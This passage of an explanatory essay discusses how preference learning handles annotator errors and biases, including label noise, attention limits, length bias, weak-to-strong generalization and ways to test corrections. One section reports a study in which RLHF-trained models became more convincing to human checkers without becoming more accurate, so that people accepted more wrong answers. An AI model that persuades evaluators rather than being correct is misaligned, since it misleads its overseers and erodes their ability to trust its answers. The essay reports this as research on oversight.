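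With 40 percent of the labels flipped in a public data set, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the method ranked 70.8 percent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9 percent for ordinary DPO and 54.1 percent for the best rival method. But the researchers had created the flips with a rule based on the same kinds of feature that their method uses, so the test shows only that the method can find errors it was designed to find. Without added flips, the method ranked more pairs correctly than ordinary DPO (73.1 against 68.2 percent), but its written answers were no better.

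The method also faces a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If one response's true win rate is 90 percent and 10 percent of labels are flipped, it wins 82 percent of the observed comparisons. A true win rate of 10 percent with 90 percent of labels flipped gives the same result. According to two of the paper's theorems, training recovers the true preferences if the flip rates are right, and the flip rates converge to the right values if the preferences are right. Neither theorem shows that the method can find both from scratch, so it has to assume that the language model learns mostly correct preferences early in training, before it starts to fit the errors.

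Annotators can also differ in how they value the same response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) represents a response's value by an average and a spread, and proves that preference pairs can't determine both. Doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every comparison unchanged. Asking whether each response passes two fixed standards solves this. For example, suppose 84 percent of judgments put a response above "acceptable", which we set at 0, and 50 percent put it above "good", which we set at 1. Under the paper's bell-curve assumption, the average and the spread are then both 1. But if all the annotators overrate confident answers, they will overrate them on these questions too.

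### Answers that people cannot check

People may reward an answer because it persuades them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human feedback for reading comprehension and programming, then asked people to check the answers within a few minutes. The training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

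A theory from July 2026 helps to explain how this can happen without any dishonesty on the annotators' part. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds that an annotator prefers one answer as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the annotator gives to it, and $\eta$ is a habit unrelated to quality, such as favoring a familiar format. An even vote can mean that two answers are about equally good or that one has a serious flaw that nobody noticed. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases, because the vote depends only on the sum $\eta + \beta\Delta$. Even if trainers know $\beta$ and there is no habit to correct for, they need about 100 times as many labels to find out which answer is better when attention falls to a tenth.

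Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answer A is best, B is second and C is worst, and C's flaws are obvious next to B but harder to notice next to A. A then wins 60 percent of votes against B and 60 percent against C, while B wins 88 percent against C. The usual Bradley-Terry reward model ranks B first because B wins more votes overall.

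Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 public votes on 32 language models and found that a single quality score per model could not explain all the votes. The misfit was small, and it could also have come from mixing different voters and questions. In another data set, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single vote contained almost no information about the size of the difference, so recording response times could help trainers interpret close votes. But comparing bars is much simpler than judging a medical answer, and people may quickly choose a false answer because it sounds convincing.

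### Strong models with weak supervisors

If annotators can't check everything, perhaps a capable model can learn what they meant in spite of their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the role of the human. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 and measured the share of the performance gap it recovered:

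$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent and a student trained on correct labels 80 percent, the share of the gap recovered is three quarters. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap when the training encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task much closer to learning human values, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

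Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) later worked out when a student can improve on its supervisor, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Let $f$ be the correct answers, $w$ the supervisor's labels and $s$ the student's answers after training. The theorem assumes that the student could represent the correct answers, that it could also represent any average of two functions it can represent, and that training finds its best fit to the labels. Then

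$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-f)^2\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[(w-f)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big].$$

If the supervisor's average squared error is 10 and the student's answers differ from the supervisor's labels by 4 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 6. The theorem guarantees an improvement equal to this difference, so it guarantees none if the student can reproduce the labels exactly.

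This explains why strong students avoid some of their supervisors' errors and copy others. A student tends not to learn scattered mistakes, but it can easily learn a simple rule such as "longer is better", and a more capable model can learn more complicated biases too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when their knowledge differed from their supervisors'. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which could make such gains harder.

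### Annotators who favor longer answers

Suppose annotators compare two answers to a medical question. The shorter one is better, but each extra 100 words adds 0.5 points to an answer's appeal.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 words | 400 words |
| Quality | 2 | 1 |
| Bonus for length | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total appeal | 2.5 | 3 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the long answer wins 62 percent of the votes. Xing proves that a consistent bias of this kind cannot be detected from the comparisons. A reward model fits them perfectly by adding the length bonus to the answer's quality, and it would fit equally well if the annotators truly valued the extra detail and had made no error.

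More data from the same annotators would only make the model more certain that the long answer is better.

More annotators would help if some favored long answers and others short ones, because their habits would partly cancel out. If nearly all of them favored long answers, adding more would only give a more precise measure of how much extra credit they give for length. Comparing annotators would show that some care more about length than others, but not which of them is right.

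The December 2025 method wouldn't repair this bias either. Its length features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, so they don't record which response is longer. The method could learn that annotators are unreliable when the lengths differ a lot, but not that they favor the longer response.

The trainers could measure the bias directly with known-answer checks. They could add 300 words of padding to copies of good answers and ask annotators to compare each copy with the unpadded version. With the bonus above, the padded copy would win 82 percent of the time, or log-odds of 1.5. About 400 such checks would measure this to within 0.25. Subtracting 1.5 from the original result's log-odds of 0.5 gives −1, so the short answer is correctly rated 1 point better.

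However, this assumes that the trainers are right about the extra words having no value, and that the bonus is the same for ordinary questions. People may rely more on length when they can't judge the content. If the bonus for 300 words rose to 2.8 on hard questions, the log-odds would be 1.8, and subtracting 1.5 would still leave the long answer ahead.

Adding deliberately bad comparison answers would correct the training data without measuring the bias. Trainers could mark the padded copies as rejected, whatever the annotators think of them. In 1,000 pairs like the one in the table, the long answer wins about 620. Adding 240 pairs in which it loses would reduce its share of wins to half, so length alone would no longer predict the label.

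But the original 620 labels would still be wrong, and a model that could detect padding might learn to reject the padded copies and still prefer long answers elsewhere. Too many padded copies would teach it that short answers are always better, and DPO tends to exaggerate such differences. Trainers can limit that risk by adding some bad answers that are too short. Neither kind of bad answer would correct a bias the trainers hadn't thought of, such as a preference for confident wording.

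### What would settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even with perfect knowledge of behavior, so no experiment can overturn it, but experiments can show whether ordinary assumptions about people are accurate enough for a particular use.

Passive records of people's choices may not be enough to separate their errors from their values. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who repeatedly chooses between two products that work 50 and 80 percent of the time. If this person mistakes half of all failures for successes, the products seem to work 75 and 90 percent of the time. An unbiased person whose products really did work that often would make the same pattern of choices, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two people apart. In a simulation of such a bias, the best classifiers still did no better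 than chance after 800 choices.

An observer who can intervene may do better. Biechy and colleagues also simulated people with confirmation bias, who explain away more failures the more they trust a product. When the observer made a product fail repeatedly, unbiased people gave up on it while biased people kept choosing it. After 16 to 27 rounds, the two groups' choices were almost completely different. The researchers point out that faking failures would be unethical with real users. The method also doesn't work for every kind of bias, and the observer needs to know in advance which kinds to consider.

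A more practical test could use questions whose answers become known later, such as whether a diagnosis was correct or a program had a hidden fault. Annotators would compare responses to these questions under normal time pressure. Researchers would randomly vary features of the responses, such as length and confidence, and record how long each judgment takes. They would estimate the annotators' biases from easy questions with known answers, use these estimates to correct the judgments on hard questions in other fields, and only then look up the answers to the hard questions. The test could compare several methods, including ordinary DPO and a strong model trained on the uncorrected judgments.

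If the corrections worked in fields not used to estimate them, trainers would have good reason to trust them on similar questions that nobody can check. Otherwise, trainers would have to measure people's errors again in each new field, and models would probably learn those errors wherever nobody could measure them.

Value judgments can't be checked against a later outcome. The closest substitute may be to give the same people more time, better information and the strongest arguments on each side, then test whether the corrected judgments predict their conclusions. Treating those conclusions as what they really want would still be a normative assumption, though many people might accept it.
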